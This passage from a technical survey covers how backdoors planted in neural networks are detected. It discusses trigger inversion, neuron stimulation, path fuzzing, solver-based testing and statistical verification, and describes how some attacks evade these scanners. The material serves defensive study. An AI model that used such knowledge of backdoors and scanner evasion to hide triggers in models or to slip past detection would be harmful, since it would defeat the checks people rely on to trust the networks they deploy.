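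Forced execution should work better on the edited neurons in *Lazare, veni foras*, because each neuron's output weights push the model toward one fixed token, whatever the text. A tester could raise each neuron's output on harmless text and see which token it promotes, or read the token from the weights, as one of the detector's five measurements partly does. The model's more than 12,000 neurons are few enough to test one at a time. Deciding which results are suspicious is harder, because ordinary neurons in the last layer also promote particular tokens, and a single token from the middle of a command looks harmless.

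## Search guided by neurons and paths in image classifiers

Many backdoors in image classifiers send every triggered image to one target class. A defender who knows nothing about the trigger can therefore search for a small change that moves any image into the same class. In this approach, called trigger inversion, an optimizer changes the input until the hidden behavior appears. The best-known version does not examine individual neurons, so it is a useful baseline for methods that follow neurons or paths.

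### The smallest patch for each class

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, describe a patch with two arrays of numbers. The pattern Δ gives a color for every pixel, and the mask m gives the degree to which that color replaces the original, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Applying the patch to an image x gives

x' = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ.

For each class t, an optimizer searches for the m and Δ that minimize

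loss(t, f(x')) + λ · |m|

over the defender's clean images. The loss is low when the network answers t, and |m| is the sum of the mask's entries, which measures the size of the patch. The method adjusts λ during the search so that the patch sends more than 99% of the clean images to class t.

If a planted trigger sends every image to class t, the smallest patch for t can't be larger than that trigger. A patch for any other class has to outweigh the normal features of the image, which should take more pixels, so a backdoored class should have an unusually small patch. Wang, Yao and colleagues compare each patch size with the median. Suppose ten classes have patches of size 16, 50, 55, 58, 60, 62, 64, 66, 70 and 75. The median is 61, and the median distance from it is 5.5. Multiplying this distance by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation, gives about 8.2. A patch's anomaly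 index is its distance from the median divided by this number, which for the smallest patch is 45 / 8.2, or about 5.5. The method flags a class if its patch is smaller than the median and its index exceeds 2. The patch of size 50 has an index of 1.3, so the method doesn't flag its class.

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored networks. They built four themselves with the *BadNets* recipe, using a white square as the trigger, to classify digits, traffic signs and two sets of faces. The other two were face recognizers from an earlier attack that used triggers designed to excite particular neurons. All six had an anomaly index above 3, and the clean versions were all below 2.

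The recovered patches worked on more than 97.5% of images, but they weren't always the planted triggers. In the four *BadNets*-style networks, they appeared in the same place as the planted triggers, sometimes with pixels missing. In the other two, they appeared elsewhere and were much smaller. One had a mask of size 311, compared with 3,481 for the attacker's trigger. Similarly, a solver given a program's path condition returns any input that satisfies it, which may not be the one the malware author intended.

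Wang, Yao and colleagues then checked whether the recovered and original triggers excite the same neurons. They ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how much their outputs differed between clean and triggered images. The backdoor still worked when they set all but the top 1% to zero. In the face recognizer with the much smaller patch, the outputs of these top neurons averaged 2.1 on clean images, 8.1 with the recovered patch and 17.1 with the original trigger. The patch evidently activated the same neurons as the attacker's trigger, but only about half as strongly.

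They considered searching for anomalies inside the network but rejected the idea, arguing that researchers couldn't yet interpret the activations of internal layers. The search therefore has to cover every class. In the network with 1,283 faces, it took 14.6 seconds per class and 5.2 hours in total, and the largest networks would have needed up to 17 days. Stopping most of the searches early reduced the 5.2 hours to 1.3.

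A more serious problem is that the optimizer can find an ordinary feature instead of the trigger. In the small network with a dormant neuron, a patch that sets x1 to 0 changes only one number and makes the network reject practically every clean input by its normal rule, x1 − x2. The planted trigger has to change both numbers, so a search for the smallest patch would never turn on the hidden neuron.

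Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, show the same thing in a trained network. They planted a yellow rectangle as the trigger for the class "airplane". Depending on its random start, Neural Cleanse recovered something close to the rectangle 60% of the time and a pattern that looked like a wing the other 40%. Neural Cleanse detected every backdoor of this type when the trigger covered at most 4% of the image, 40% of them when it covered 6%, and none when it covered more. In another CIFAR-10 test with triggers covering 6% of the image, using fewer clean images lowered detection from about 67% with all 50,000 training images to 20% with one image per class.

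### Raising one neuron at a time

ABS stands for Artificial Brain Stimulation, after the practice of studying brains by applying a current to selected neurons. Liu, Lee and colleagues assume that a single trigger sends any image to the target class. They also assume that some single neuron represents the trigger, so that the network answers with the target class whenever the neuron's output falls in a certain range. The defender needs the network and one clean image per class. The search has five steps:

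1. Run a clean image through the network and record every neuron's output.
2. Pick one neuron, hold the others in its layer at their recorded values, and recalculate the later layers while the chosen neuron's value varies over a wide range. This gives a curve for each class.
3. Measure how far each class's curve rises above its recorded value at its peak. Repeat this with images of other classes and keep the smallest rise, so that a neuron scores well only if it raises the class on every image.
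4. Subtract the second-largest of these class scores from the largest. The neurons with the biggest differences become candidates.
5. For each candidate, optimize an input pattern that brings the neuron into the suspicious range. If stamping that pattern on the clean images sends them all to the same class, report a backdoor.

The subtraction in step 4 matters because neurons for ordinary features often raise the outputs for several classes at once. In one network, a clean neuron and a neuron that carried a backdoor both strongly raised the output for class 0, but the clean neuron also raised the output for class 7.

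For a ReLU network, the curves in step 2 consist of straight pieces. If the chosen neuron has value z, a neuron in the next layer outputs ReLU(w · z + c), where c is the combined contribution of the neurons held fixed. This output bends at z = −c/w, where the later neuron switches on or off. Each bend is therefore a border between two activation patterns of the later layers, and sweeping z produces a series of patterns, including ones that clean images never produce.

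Calculating every bend exactly could take on the order of N^k steps for k layers of N neurons, and took hours on a large network. ABS therefore samples points along the curve and adds more wherever three neighboring points don't lie on a line. A narrow peak could still fall between samples, so ABS shifts the sample points slightly from class to class. When one class's curve bends, ABS samples every class's curve more closely.

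Steps 2 to 4 amount to forced execution, and step 5 searches for an input that leads to the forced state. Liu, Lee and colleagues argue that this search also separates planted neurons from ordinary ones. A trigger has to work on any image, so a planted neuron's value should be able to change almost independently of its neighbors. An ordinary neuron is tied to other features, so there may be no input that pushes it to the forced value without changing them too. Because the method sweeps a range of values, the tester also doesn't have to guess a single realistic one, which was the difficulty with forcing neurons in the previous section.

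The three small example networks show what the assumption of a single neuron costs:

| What is rare | Neuron value that makes every clean input a "reject" | Highest value a real input can produce | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant neuron: x1 − x2 − 40·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.9) | above 0.025 | 0.1 | trigger exists and step 5 can look for it |
| Unusual magnitude: 3 − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2) | above 1.5 | 2 | trigger exists and step 5 can look for it |
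| Rare combination: 0.6 − ReLU(x1 − 0.5) − ReLU(x2 − 0.5) | above 0.6 | 0.5 | step 5 fails and the search discards a real backdoor |

In the last row, neither neuron is strong enough alone, because the trigger works by turning on both. Liu, Lee and colleagues say that ABS could stimulate groups of neurons with little new code, but the search would be much larger. For example, a layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs.

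Liu, Lee and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean networks, covering seven network designs and six datasets. Using one image per class, ABS detected over 90% of the backdoored networks in most settings. Some of the attacks used an Instagram filter as the trigger, which changes every pixel in a way that depends on the image, so a search for a small patch would not find it. The test was large for its time, but they planted these backdoors to evaluate their own method, and the triggers fit its assumptions.

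### Fuzzing a path

The method most similar to path search in malware is *CatchBackdoor* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2021; conference version 2024). It starts from the path that a clean input takes through the network and changes that path step by step until it resembles the path of a triggered input.

The definition of a path rests on gradients. If φ is a neuron's output, x an input, y its correct class and L the network's loss on that answer, the neuron's contribution is

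ξ = ∂L(x, y) / ∂φ.

In a convolutional layer, φ is the average output of a whole filter. When the output of a neuron with a large contribution rises, the network moves away from the correct answer. The path of an input consists of the k neurons with the largest contributions in each layer and the connections between them, where k is normally 3.

Unlike an activation pattern, such a path includes only a few influential neurons, some of which can be off. In the small network with the dormant neuron, raising the hidden neuron's output by a small amount changes the result 40 times as much as raising x1 by the same amount. This holds even on a clean input where the neuron is off, so its contribution would stand out. Finding an input that turns the neuron on is harder, because a ReLU that is off has zero slope and the gradient therefore gives the search no direction. Averaging over a whole filter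 probably helps, since some part of the filter's output is often above zero.

CatchBackdoor starts from a seed, either a clean image or random noise, and finds its path. It then repeatedly increases the contributions of the neurons on the current path, recording the new path each time. The neurons that appear most often form the "critical path". CatchBackdoor takes the derivative of this path (presumably of its neurons' combined contributions) with respect to the input and adds half the result to the seed, producing one candidate triggered image per seed. Jin and colleagues call the procedure fuzzing, but it follows gradients, whereas the fuzzing that Botacin applied to malware is random.

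In one run, the network classified handwritten digits and had a backdoor that made it classify triggered images as 9. The seed was an image of a 0. By the eighth step, the most influential neuron in the fifth layer had changed from number 68 to number 3, while the network still classified the image as 0. After 30 steps, the most influential neuron in every layer was the same as for a real triggered image, and the network classified the image as 9. A seed of random noise, which the network initially classified as 2, ended on the same path.

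CatchBackdoor runs the network on all the candidate images and calculates the label change rate, which is the share of images that the network assigns to the most common predicted class. If this rate exceeds 50%, CatchBackdoor reports a backdoor with that class as the target. In a network with ten classes, images spread evenly across the classes would give a rate of about 10%.

As in concolic testing, the search starts from a real run and alters it, and the final step runs the network on an actual input. But CatchBackdoor follows a single gradient to one endpoint, without solving path conditions, keeping a list of unexplored branches or trying both sides of a branch. The sandbox that Moser and colleagues built tries alternatives until it runs out of them or out of time, whereas CatchBackdoor relies on every seed converging on the same endpoint.

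### Evidence that the search converges

Jin and colleagues support this assumption with two experiments. In the first, they set the most influential neuron path of the original class to zero in 500 clean images and substituted the values from another class's path. Between 84% and 97% of the images changed to the other class, compared with about 10% with randomly chosen replacement neurons. A few neurons therefore determine the predicted class, but this holds for any class in any network, so it isn't specific to backdoors.

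The second experiment used a small digit recognizer with five different backdoors. As the search ran, Jin and colleagues measured the overlap between its current path and the path of real triggered images, which is the number of neurons in both paths divided by the number in either. The overlap rose for about 35 iterations, then leveled off at around 0.6, whether the search started from a clean digit, random noise or an image from another dataset. If the two paths are equally long, an overlap of 0.6 means that they share three quarters of their neurons. That is close enough to trigger the payload but well short of recovering the attacker's path. The experiment covers only one small network.

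The 50% threshold was based on the label change rates of 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks, with 1,000 candidate images each. Most backdoored networks had clearly higher rates, while the clean ones stayed below 50%. With thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6, the AUC was usually above 0.9. AUC normally summarizes performance over all thresholds, but for a single threshold it is the average of the share of backdoored networks caught and the share of clean networks cleared, so 0.9 still allows a noticeable number of errors. The 50 backdoored networks came from only three kinds of attack.

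### Comparison with other scanners

The main comparison covers 11 attacks on seven networks, from small digit recognizers to VGG-19, which has about 140 million weights. One attack doesn't work on black-and-white digits, which leaves 74 combinations of attack and network. The table gives label change rates for AlexNet, an image classifier for CIFAR-10, and the number of the 74 combinations that each method detected. K-Arm and UNICORN are later trigger-inversion methods.

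| Backdoor | Neural Cleanse | ABS | K-Arm | UNICORN | CatchBackdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* patch | 81.6% | 90.4% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 93.6% |
| Bullseye Polytope (clean-label) | not detected | 68.0% | 74.2% | 69.0% | 72.4% |
| Sleeper Agent (clean-label) | not detected | 72.6% | 66.6% | 67.2% | 70.2% |
| Adversarial embedding | not detected | not detected | not detected | 79.8% | 83.0% |
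| Deep feature space | not detected | not detected | 51.2% | 63.2% | 61.4% |
| Combinations detected, all networks | 39 of 74 | 60 of 74 | 67 of 74 | 74 of 74 | 74 of 74 |

In adversarial embedding, the attacker trains the network so that triggered images produce internal activations similar to those of clean images. ABS failed to detect this attack in all seven networks, which is consistent with its assumption that a single neuron is responsible for the backdoor. In VGG-19, CatchBackdoor did poorly on the same attack when its path had only one neuron per layer, but its detection rate rose above 65% with three. Jin and colleagues conclude that several neurons produce the behavior together. This indirectly supports the view that backdoors use rare combinations of neurons, though the behavior could also come from several neurons with slightly unusual values.

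Jin and colleagues emphasize that CatchBackdoor is weaker against clean-label attacks. They suggest that the critical path isn't strongly related to the target class in these backdoors, so the search can converge on a misleading path. However, the gaps are small. Against the Sleeper Agent attack, K-Arm reached 86.8% and CatchBackdoor reached 82.0% on LeNet-4, one of the digit recognizers, while CatchBackdoor did better than K-Arm on AlexNet.

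The label change rate also falls in larger networks. Averaged over the ten attacks that every network faced, it is about 83% for the three networks that recognize digits and just under 80% for VGG-16 and VGG-19. Jin and colleagues attribute the drop to redundant neurons in deep networks, whose outputs can be about as large as those of the neurons on the path. All of these networks are much smaller than modern language models, so the results don't show how far the trend continues.

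The search handles large triggers better than a search for small patches does. On AlexNet, the rate was still 70.2% with a trigger of 22 × 22 pixels, which covers almost half of a 32 × 32 image. Neural Cleanse stopped detecting the backdoor at 10 × 10 and K-Arm at 18 × 18. Starting from random noise instead of clean images gave rates between 60% and 90%, so a defender who has no data can use the method. It takes about as long as ABS and roughly half as long as Neural Cleanse on the larger networks, because it doesn't search each class separately.

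CatchBackdoor's clearest failure was on Marksman, a backdoor by Doan and colleagues that lets the attacker choose the target class for each image. CatchBackdoor didn't detect it, and UNICORN did so only narrowly, at 56.2%. CatchBackdoor assumes a single target class, and with several targets the seeds have no single path to converge on. But Jin and colleagues report detecting backdoors that shift every class to a different one, at rates of 62% to 89%, by looking for a path for each class. The search therefore seems to fail on Marksman because the attacker can choose the class freely.

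They also tested two attacks by attackers who know the method. One trains the network so that neurons in a layer contribute nearly equally, and the other makes the contributions on triggered images resemble those on clean ones. The label change rate stayed at 85% or above against both. But the developers of a defense have little incentive to design the strongest attack on it, and neither attack targets the assumption that there is only one target class, which Marksman had already shown to be the weak point.

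The comparison has two other problems. First, the label change rate measures how well the candidate images work, and a rate of 90% doesn't detect more backdoors than a rate of 70% if both exceed the threshold. UNICORN does as well as CatchBackdoor by the count in the table's last row, so the claim of roughly doubled performance holds only against older methods. Second, the figures for Neural Cleanse are hard to reconcile with its developers' results. Their recovered patches worked on more than 97.5% of images, but the patches in this comparison worked on only 79% to 84% for *BadNets* backdoors. The networks differed, but a method that keeps adjusting a patch until it works on more than 99% of its own images should probably have done better.

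Liu, Lee and colleagues found Neural Cleanse much weaker than their own method, ABS, and Jin and colleagues found ABS weaker than theirs, CatchBackdoor. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) observe in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* that each defense targets a particular class of attacks and usually works well only under particular assumptions about the attacker. A group that chooses both the attacks and the defense can easily, without intending to, choose attacks that suit the defense's assumptions.

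### Neuron coverage as a search goal

Software testers often measure how much of a program their tests have run, then generate new inputs to reach the rest. The equivalent for a neural network is neuron coverage, which in the simplest case is the share of neurons that at least one test input activates. A tester could use it to look for backdoors by generating inputs that activate neurons that clean data does not, much as the hardware testers target rare branches.

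How well this would work varies across the small networks. For the dormant neuron, full coverage requires an input with x1 + x2 > 1.9, and nearly any such input that the honest rule accepts reveals the payload. In the network with a rare combination, clean inputs turn on each neuron separately, so simple coverage is complete before the trigger appears. Covering pairs of neurons would require an input with both on, but the search could stop at (0.6, 0.6), where the output is 0.4 and the network still accepts. The tester would have to keep searching inside the new pattern. In the network with an unusual magnitude, one clean input fully covers both single neurons and pairs. The search would continue only under a measure that includes each neuron's range of values, such as the corner-case regions in *DeepGauge*.

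Reaching a new pattern also doesn't show that the search has found a backdoor, because ordinary images reach new patterns too, as the digit and traffic-sign monitors showed. A coverage search would need a second test of the output, such as whether many different images now land in the same class. ABS can be described as a search of this kind, since it covers the whole range of each neuron in turn and counts a value as suspicious only if it raises the score of one class on every image. CatchBackdoor concentrates on the neurons that most affect the answer instead of aiming for coverage. This saves a lot of computation, but it can miss a backdoor that lies off the path of steepest change.

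### Patches that nobody planted

All three scanners treat a pattern that forces one class as evidence of a backdoor, but clean networks have such patterns too. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports a very small patch that acts as a trigger in a VGG-16 trained on clean data by a standard procedure and looks much like a planted trigger. In a clean DenseNet-161, triggers that varied in position and pattern from image to image made the network classify every cat as a bird. Some phrases had a similar effect on a text classifier downloaded from the internet. The paper concludes that backdoors may be inherent in normally trained networks, as vulnerabilities are in ordinary software.

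A network learns features that are strong evidence for a class, such as wings for an airplane or antlers for a deer. A patch with a concentrated version of such a feature can outweigh the rest of the image without using a rare path. In the small network, the patch that sets x1 to 0 is a natural trigger of this type, since it uses the honest rule and leaves the hidden neuron off.

Neural Cleanse tries to avoid the problem by checking whether one class is much easier to force than the others, but this works less well when there are many classes. In the backdoored network with 1,283 faces, it flagged the right class and 23 classes without a backdoor. The extra flags could have come from chance, since about 2.3% of classes, or around 29 in this network, would fall below the threshold if patch sizes followed a normal distribution. But no classes were flagged in the clean version of the network,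 so the backdoor training may also have made other faces easier to imitate. Wang, Yao and colleagues argue that the extra flags are harmless because these classes really are more vulnerable and the repair procedure fixes them all. Their argument is reasonable for someone who wants a more robust network, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide whether a supplier sabotaged it.

ABS sets a stricter test, since its pattern has to send images of every other class to the target. This should exclude triggers that only make the network classify cats as birds, but it also excludes planted backdoors that work on only one class of image, which attackers can build if they know what scanners look for. To catch those, a defender has to search every pair of source and target classes. That takes 90 searches instead of 10 for ten classes, and 1,806 for the 43 classes of the traffic-sign network. Each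 additional search could also find a pattern that nobody planted.

*Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*, a dissertation that includes ABS, proposes a later method for distinguishing injected triggers from natural features. The method compares the features behind a recovered trigger with the natural features of the classes, so a pattern that only imitates a deer's antlers doesn't count as an attack. This reduces false alarms from concentrated features, but an attacker could respond by choosing a trigger that resembles a natural feature.

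Scans of downloaded networks are hard to interpret because nobody knows which networks have backdoors. Liu, Lee and colleagues scanned 30 and found suspicious behavior in at least one. Jin and colleagues scanned 200 from a public collection, half of which estimated age and half gender. Neural Cleanse, ABS and CatchBackdoor all flagged the same two age models and one gender model as suspicious. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the cause could be a natural trigger, and the matching results don't rule this out, because all three scanners look for the same symptom. The gender models have only two classes, so the most common answer always accounts for at least half of the images, and a 50% threshold on the label change rate as Jin and colleagues define it would flag practically every one. They report low rates for most of the models, so they presumably counted only the images whose answer changed.

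## Exact search with constraint solvers and verifiers

When a gradient-based scanner finds no trigger, the network may be clean or the optimizer may have missed one. For any one activation path, a constraint solver can either find an input that triggers the hidden behavior or prove that none exists.

### Solving the two-input network

The two-input network with the dormant neuron is small enough to solve by hand. Written out with all its ReLU neurons, it is

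```
h1 = ReLU(x1)
h2 = ReLU(x2)
h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.9)
f  = h1 − h2 − 40·h3
```

where both inputs lie between 0 and 1 and a positive output means "accept". Three neurons have eight on/off patterns. If we leave aside inputs that are exactly 0, h1 and h2 are always on, so the six patterns in which either of them is off contradict the limits on the inputs. Two patterns remain. For each one we can ask the solver for an input that the honest rule accepts (x1 > x2) and the network rejects (f < 0).

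| Pattern | Path condition | Output on this path | Accepted by the honest rule, rejected by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| h3 off | x1 + x2 ≤ 1.9 | x1 − x2 | impossible, since x1 − x2 can't be both positive and negative |
| h3 on | x1 + x2 > 1.9 | 76 − 39·x1 − 41·x2 | possible, for example (1, 0.95) |

The hidden path has a single condition, x1 + x2 > 1.9, which (1, 0.95) satisfies. The solver also needs the output condition f < 0, because with only the path condition it might return (1, 0.901), where the payload is too weak to change the answer. With both conditions and x1 set to 1, x2 must be above 37/41, or about 0.902. The ten-input version is no harder, since setting every input to 0.995 meets its condition.

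This was easy because we knew which neuron to look at and what the honest rule was. In a real network we know neither. Without the rule, we could only ask the solver for an input that the network rejects, and (0.2, 0.8) would be a correct answer that has nothing to do with the backdoor. Nobody can write down the honest rule for recognizing a stop sign, which is why people train networks to do it. Solver-based studies therefore test some weaker property that any good network should have, and what they can find depends on the property they choose.

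### One pixel at a time

Gopinath and colleagues chose the property that changing one or two pixels shouldn't change the answer. Their tool, DeepCheck, works on a digit classifier with 784 inputs followed by four layers of ten neurons, which is right on 92% of images. After translating the network into a program, DeepCheck runs an image through it and records the path. It then makes one pixel an unknown, p, and keeps the other 783 at their recorded values. Each neuron's test becomes

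B + C · p > 0 (or ≤ 0),

with B and C known, so the whole path condition confines p to an interval. Within that interval every class's score is a linear function of p, and the solver looks for a value at which another class wins.

A problem with only one unknown is simple in theory, but Gopinath and colleagues report that it can be difficult for a general-purpose solver, which must first parse and simplify very long expressions.

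The DeepCheck experiments used ten images, one of each digit. Every image had at least one pixel that could change the network's answer, and the image of a 7 had 47. For the image of a 3, only one pixel worked, and DeepCheck found it on the 346th attempt when it tried the pixels in order. When it first ranked the pixels by their contribution to the answer, the same measure that Høyheim and colleagues use, the right pixel came 21st. DeepCheck also tried all 741 pairs of the 39 top-ranked pixels, and between 48 and 651 of them worked, depending on the image.

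These are adversarial inputs, which are inputs changed slightly to make an ordinary network err. Nobody had planted a backdoor in this classifier. DeepCheck would also miss the dormant neuron in the two-input network, because it requires the activation pattern to stay the same. With the clean input (1, 0) and x2 as the unknown, the path condition is x2 ≤ 0.9, and the output on that path is 1 − x2, which never falls below 0.1. The trigger lies just above x2 = 0.9, outside the path DeepCheck searches. DeepCheck would do better on 3 − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2), the network whose trigger is an unusual magnitude. With the clean input (0.3, 0.7) and x1 as the unknown, solving 3 − 2·(x1 + 0.7) < 0 gives x1 > 0.8, which is on the same path.

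### Solving for neurons that no test has turned on

DeepConcolic, a tool by Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, does leave the path. It starts from one or more images and a list of coverage goals, such as turning each neuron on at least once. For that goal, it repeats three steps:

1. Run the current test inputs and find the neuron that is still uncovered but comes closest to turning on, together with the input that brings it there.
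2. Keep every neuron in the earlier layers in the state it has for that input, require the chosen neuron's sum to be at least zero, and solve the resulting linear inequalities for the nearest new input.
3. Add the new input to the tests if it is close enough to a known image. Otherwise try again, and drop the goal when the time allowed for it runs out.

This is the closest counterpart in networks to concolic testing of programs. Because step 2 fixes the states of all the earlier layers, a failure shows only that the neuron can't turn on with those states. It might still turn on with others.

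The two-input network shows how such a search would handle a backdoor. DeepConcolic would make h3 a goal, since no clean input turns it on. The two inputs sum to 1 on clean data, and that sum must rise by 0.9 to reach the goal. Starting from (0.55, 0.45), the nearest solution is (1, 0.9), which raises each input by 0.45. The neuron's sum there is exactly zero, which meets the goal as DeepConcolic defines it, but the output is 0.1 and the network accepts, just as the honest rule does. The nearest solution always lies on this border, where the payload has no effect yet, so a tester looking for backdoors would have to demand a margin. Requiring the neuron's sum to be at least 0.05, for example, would give (1, 0.95). The tester would also have to allow inputs far from any clean one, because reaching the goal means changing at least one input by 0.45 or more, while the largest change that Sun,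 Wu and colleagues allowed in an adversarial image was 0.3 per pixel.

The DeepConcolic experiments used one classifier for digits and one for CIFAR-10 photographs, with unreported layer sizes. Starting from a single image, and with a limit on how much any pixel could change, the tests covered 97.6% of the neurons in the digit network and 85.0% in the other. DeepXplore, which follows gradients, covered between 78% and 83% but finished in seconds, while DeepConcolic had a limit of 12 hours.

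Adversarial images also made up 0.02% to 13.9% of the tests, depending on the network, the coverage goal and the distance measure. Some differed from a correctly classified image by one gray level per pixel. As with DeepCheck, neither network had a planted backdoor. Sun, Wu and colleagues also had limited success with goals that push a neuron beyond its usual range of values, which are the goals that matter for a trigger of unusual magnitude.

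### Test inputs that reveal tampering

If the defender has a trusted copy of the network, the missing rule is less of a problem, because the copy defines the right answers. *Sensitive Samples Revisited* (Docena, Wahl and colleagues, 2021) considers someone who trains a network and uploads it to a cloud service that may alter the weights. The owner can then only send inputs and read outputs, so she wants a "sensitive sample", an input for which the original and an altered network give clearly different outputs.

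Finding a single input that exposes every possible alteration takes too much computation, so Docena and colleagues model only one typical backdoor attack. They assume the attacker raises 30% of the weights into the output neuron by between 0.05 and 0.25 and leaves the rest unchanged or lowers them. The solver then looks for a change to a photograph that shifts the output score by at least 1 while the original network still gives the right answer.

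The test network tells speed-limit signs from stop signs in 14 × 14 pixel images and has 60 ReLU neurons in layers of 30, 20 and 10. Z3, which DeepCheck also uses, needed about a minute. When Docena and colleagues planted a backdoor in the network, the sample's output probability moved by 7.4 percentage points, above their 1-point threshold for reporting an attack. Storing the original weights at a different precision, a harmless change that a cloud service might make, moved the probability by less than 0.001 points.

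The solver failed on larger networks, handling only two of the six sizes when given the whole problem at once. Docena and colleagues traced this to the ReLU neurons, each of which splits the problem into two cases. They ran the training data through the network and counted how often each neuron was on. Their method first fixes every neuron in its more common state, so the solver has no cases to split. If no solution exists, the method frees the neuron whose state varies most and tries again, continuing from the least to the most predictable neuron. This solved five of the six sizes, up to 120 ReLU neurons, but ran out of resources at 180.

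This order is wrong for finding a hidden trigger. A dormant neuron is off on all the training data, so the method would free it last, when the solver has almost all the cases to consider and is slowest. The order does suit Docena and colleagues' goal of finding samples that look like ordinary images. Reversing the order wouldn't single out the backdoor. In an illustration with ten neurons and 1,000 inputs, one neuron was always off and another always on, and neither was related to an attack.

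A sensitive sample also doesn't reveal the trigger. The owner can use it to detect that someone changed the weights, which she could also do by comparing the two files if she could download the altered copy. People who receive a network from a stranger have no original to compare it with.

### Proving that no trigger exists

Constraint solvers and verifiers are best suited to checking the property behind trigger inversion, that no single patch should make a network assign nearly every image to one class. In *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, Pham and Sun (2022) try to prove that a network has this property for a target class, trigger height and width, and success rate θ chosen by the user. The trigger can be any patch of that size that replaces the same pixels with the same values in every image.

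The guarantee is statistical. The algorithm returns "safe" only if there is enough evidence, at error rates the user sets, that no trigger of the given shape sends at least a fraction θ of the images to the given class. The guarantee doesn't cover other shapes or target classes, and it allows triggers that succeed on less than a fraction θ of the images.

The algorithm repeatedly draws K images at random and tries to prove that no patch works on all K of them. Suppose a trigger with a success rate of at least θ exists. It works on all K images with a probability of at least θ^K, so the proof can succeed in at most a share

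1 − θ^K

of the rounds. For θ = 0.9 and K = 5 this is 1 − 0.59, or about 41%. If the proof succeeds clearly more often than that, such a trigger is very unlikely to exist. Pham and Sun set the error rates to 1% and treat anything within one percentage point of the 41% as undecided. By the formula of their statistical test, 95 successful proofs in a row are then enough. In a digit classifier with three layers of ten neurons, class 0 took exactly 95 rounds. Class 2 took 188, so some of its proofs must have failed.

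With K = 1, the proof would usually fail, because some patch can make the network misclassify almost any single image. With K = 10, each proof is more likely to succeed, but 1 − θ^K rises to 65%, and the test needs at least 150 rounds.

Each proof uses abstract interpretation, which calculates limits on every neuron's output layer by layer instead of following each path separately. The pixels under the patch may take any value from 0 to 1, while the others keep their values from the image. If the upper limit on the target class's score is below the lower limit on another class's score, no patch at that position works on that image. Otherwise, a solver checks whether the same patch values could satisfy the constraints from all K images. A 3 × 3 patch has 676 possible positions in a 28 × 28 image, and each must be checked.

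For the network with a rare combination, the proof depends on how tight the limits are. The network's output is 0.6 − ReLU(x1 − 0.5) − ReLU(x2 − 0.5), and clean inputs satisfy x1 + x2 = 1. With only an interval for each neuron, both neurons lie between 0 and 0.5, so the output could be as low as −0.4 and we can't rule out "reject". The intervals don't capture that the two neurons are never on together. DeepPoly, the method that Pham and Sun use, also keeps a linear limit for each neuron. Here the first neuron is at most 0.5·x1 and the second at most 0.5·x2, so their sum is at most 0.5·(x1 + x2) = 0.5. The output is therefore at least 0.1, which proves that the network accepts every clean input. In deeper networks even linear limits become loose, and the algorithm then returns "unknown".

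Pham and Sun ran the full statistical test on six networks trained on clean digits. The table covers the four whose outcomes they describe in most detail, with K = 5 and a 3 × 3 patch. Sigmoid is a smooth activation function.

| Network | Classes verified, θ = 0.9 | Average time per class, θ = 0.9 | Average time per class, θ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 3 layers of 10 | 10 of 10 | 32 min | 56 min |
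| ReLU, 5 layers of 50 | 10 of 10 | 5.7 h | 9.2 h |
| Sigmoid, 3 layers of 10 | 10 of 10 | 47 min | 93 min |
| Sigmoid, 5 layers of 50 | 9 of 10 | 7.9 h | 10 h (the limit) |

The other two networks use tanh, a different smooth activation function, for which the bounds are looser. On the larger one, the algorithm reached the ten-hour limit in every setting. In the smaller one, which had no planted backdoor, it found 3 × 3 patches that sent at least 80% of images to class 2 or class 5. These patches are natural triggers, which exact methods find as gradient-based scanners do.

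A wider experiment covered 51 clean networks, including one with 1,024 neurons in each layer and three convolutional ones. Pham and Sun attempted one proof for each class on the first 100 test images and succeeded in 455 of 510 cases (89%). The small networks took between 14 seconds and 6 hours, and the largest took about 4 hours per class.

Each proof behind the 89% shows only that no patch works on every one of those images. A planted trigger with a 99% success rate would fail on at least one of them more than half the time, so a network with such a trigger could still pass. Only the repeated test on small sets supports a claim about success rates, and the largest network for which Pham and Sun report such a result has 250 hidden neurons.

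Users can extend the guarantee to some other attacks. If they don't know the trigger's shape, they can choose a square large enough to contain it, though the answer is then more likely to be "unknown". For a backdoor that affects only one class of image, they can restrict the test to that class. They can also cover some triggers that vary from image to image, such as a particular image filter, by describing the trigger as a function of the original image. The test would probably still return "unknown" for a trigger that covers the whole image, and the guarantee doesn't cover reflections or most other triggers that vary with the image.

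The guarantee also applies to the network only as an exact mathematical function. *No Soundness in the Real World*, a 2025 paper on verifying deployed networks, describes backdoors that respond to the computing environment, such as the machine's numerical precision, rather than to the input. They resemble the logic bomb that checks its own process number. These backdoors need very large weights and are easy to spot in their present form, but a proof about the network's response to patches would not cover them.

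Later work on guarantees includes *CBD* (2023), which proposes a certified backdoor detector based on a quantity called local dominant probability. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, cites the algorithm by Pham and Sun as the verification procedure for essentially this problem and proves that the problem is, in the worst case, harder than certifying single images against small changes. Image size is also an obstacle, since a 224 × 224 photograph has about 49,000 positions for a 3 × 3 patch, 73 times as many as a digit image.

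### Solving for an unknown trigger

A verifier can also search a backdoored network for its trigger. *VPN* (Sun, Usman and colleagues, 2022) does this with Marabou, a solver built for neural networks. The tool takes a clean image, a position for a 3 × 3 patch and a target class, and uses Marabou to search for nine pixel values that make the network output that class. If it finds some, it tries the same patch on the other test images. If the patch fails on too many of them, the tool excludes those values and runs the solver again.

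This avoids both difficulties from the two-input example. The search doesn't require knowing which activation pattern matters, because the solver covers every pattern the nine pixels can produce. A wrong answer is also easy to define, since no patch should send many different digits to the same class.

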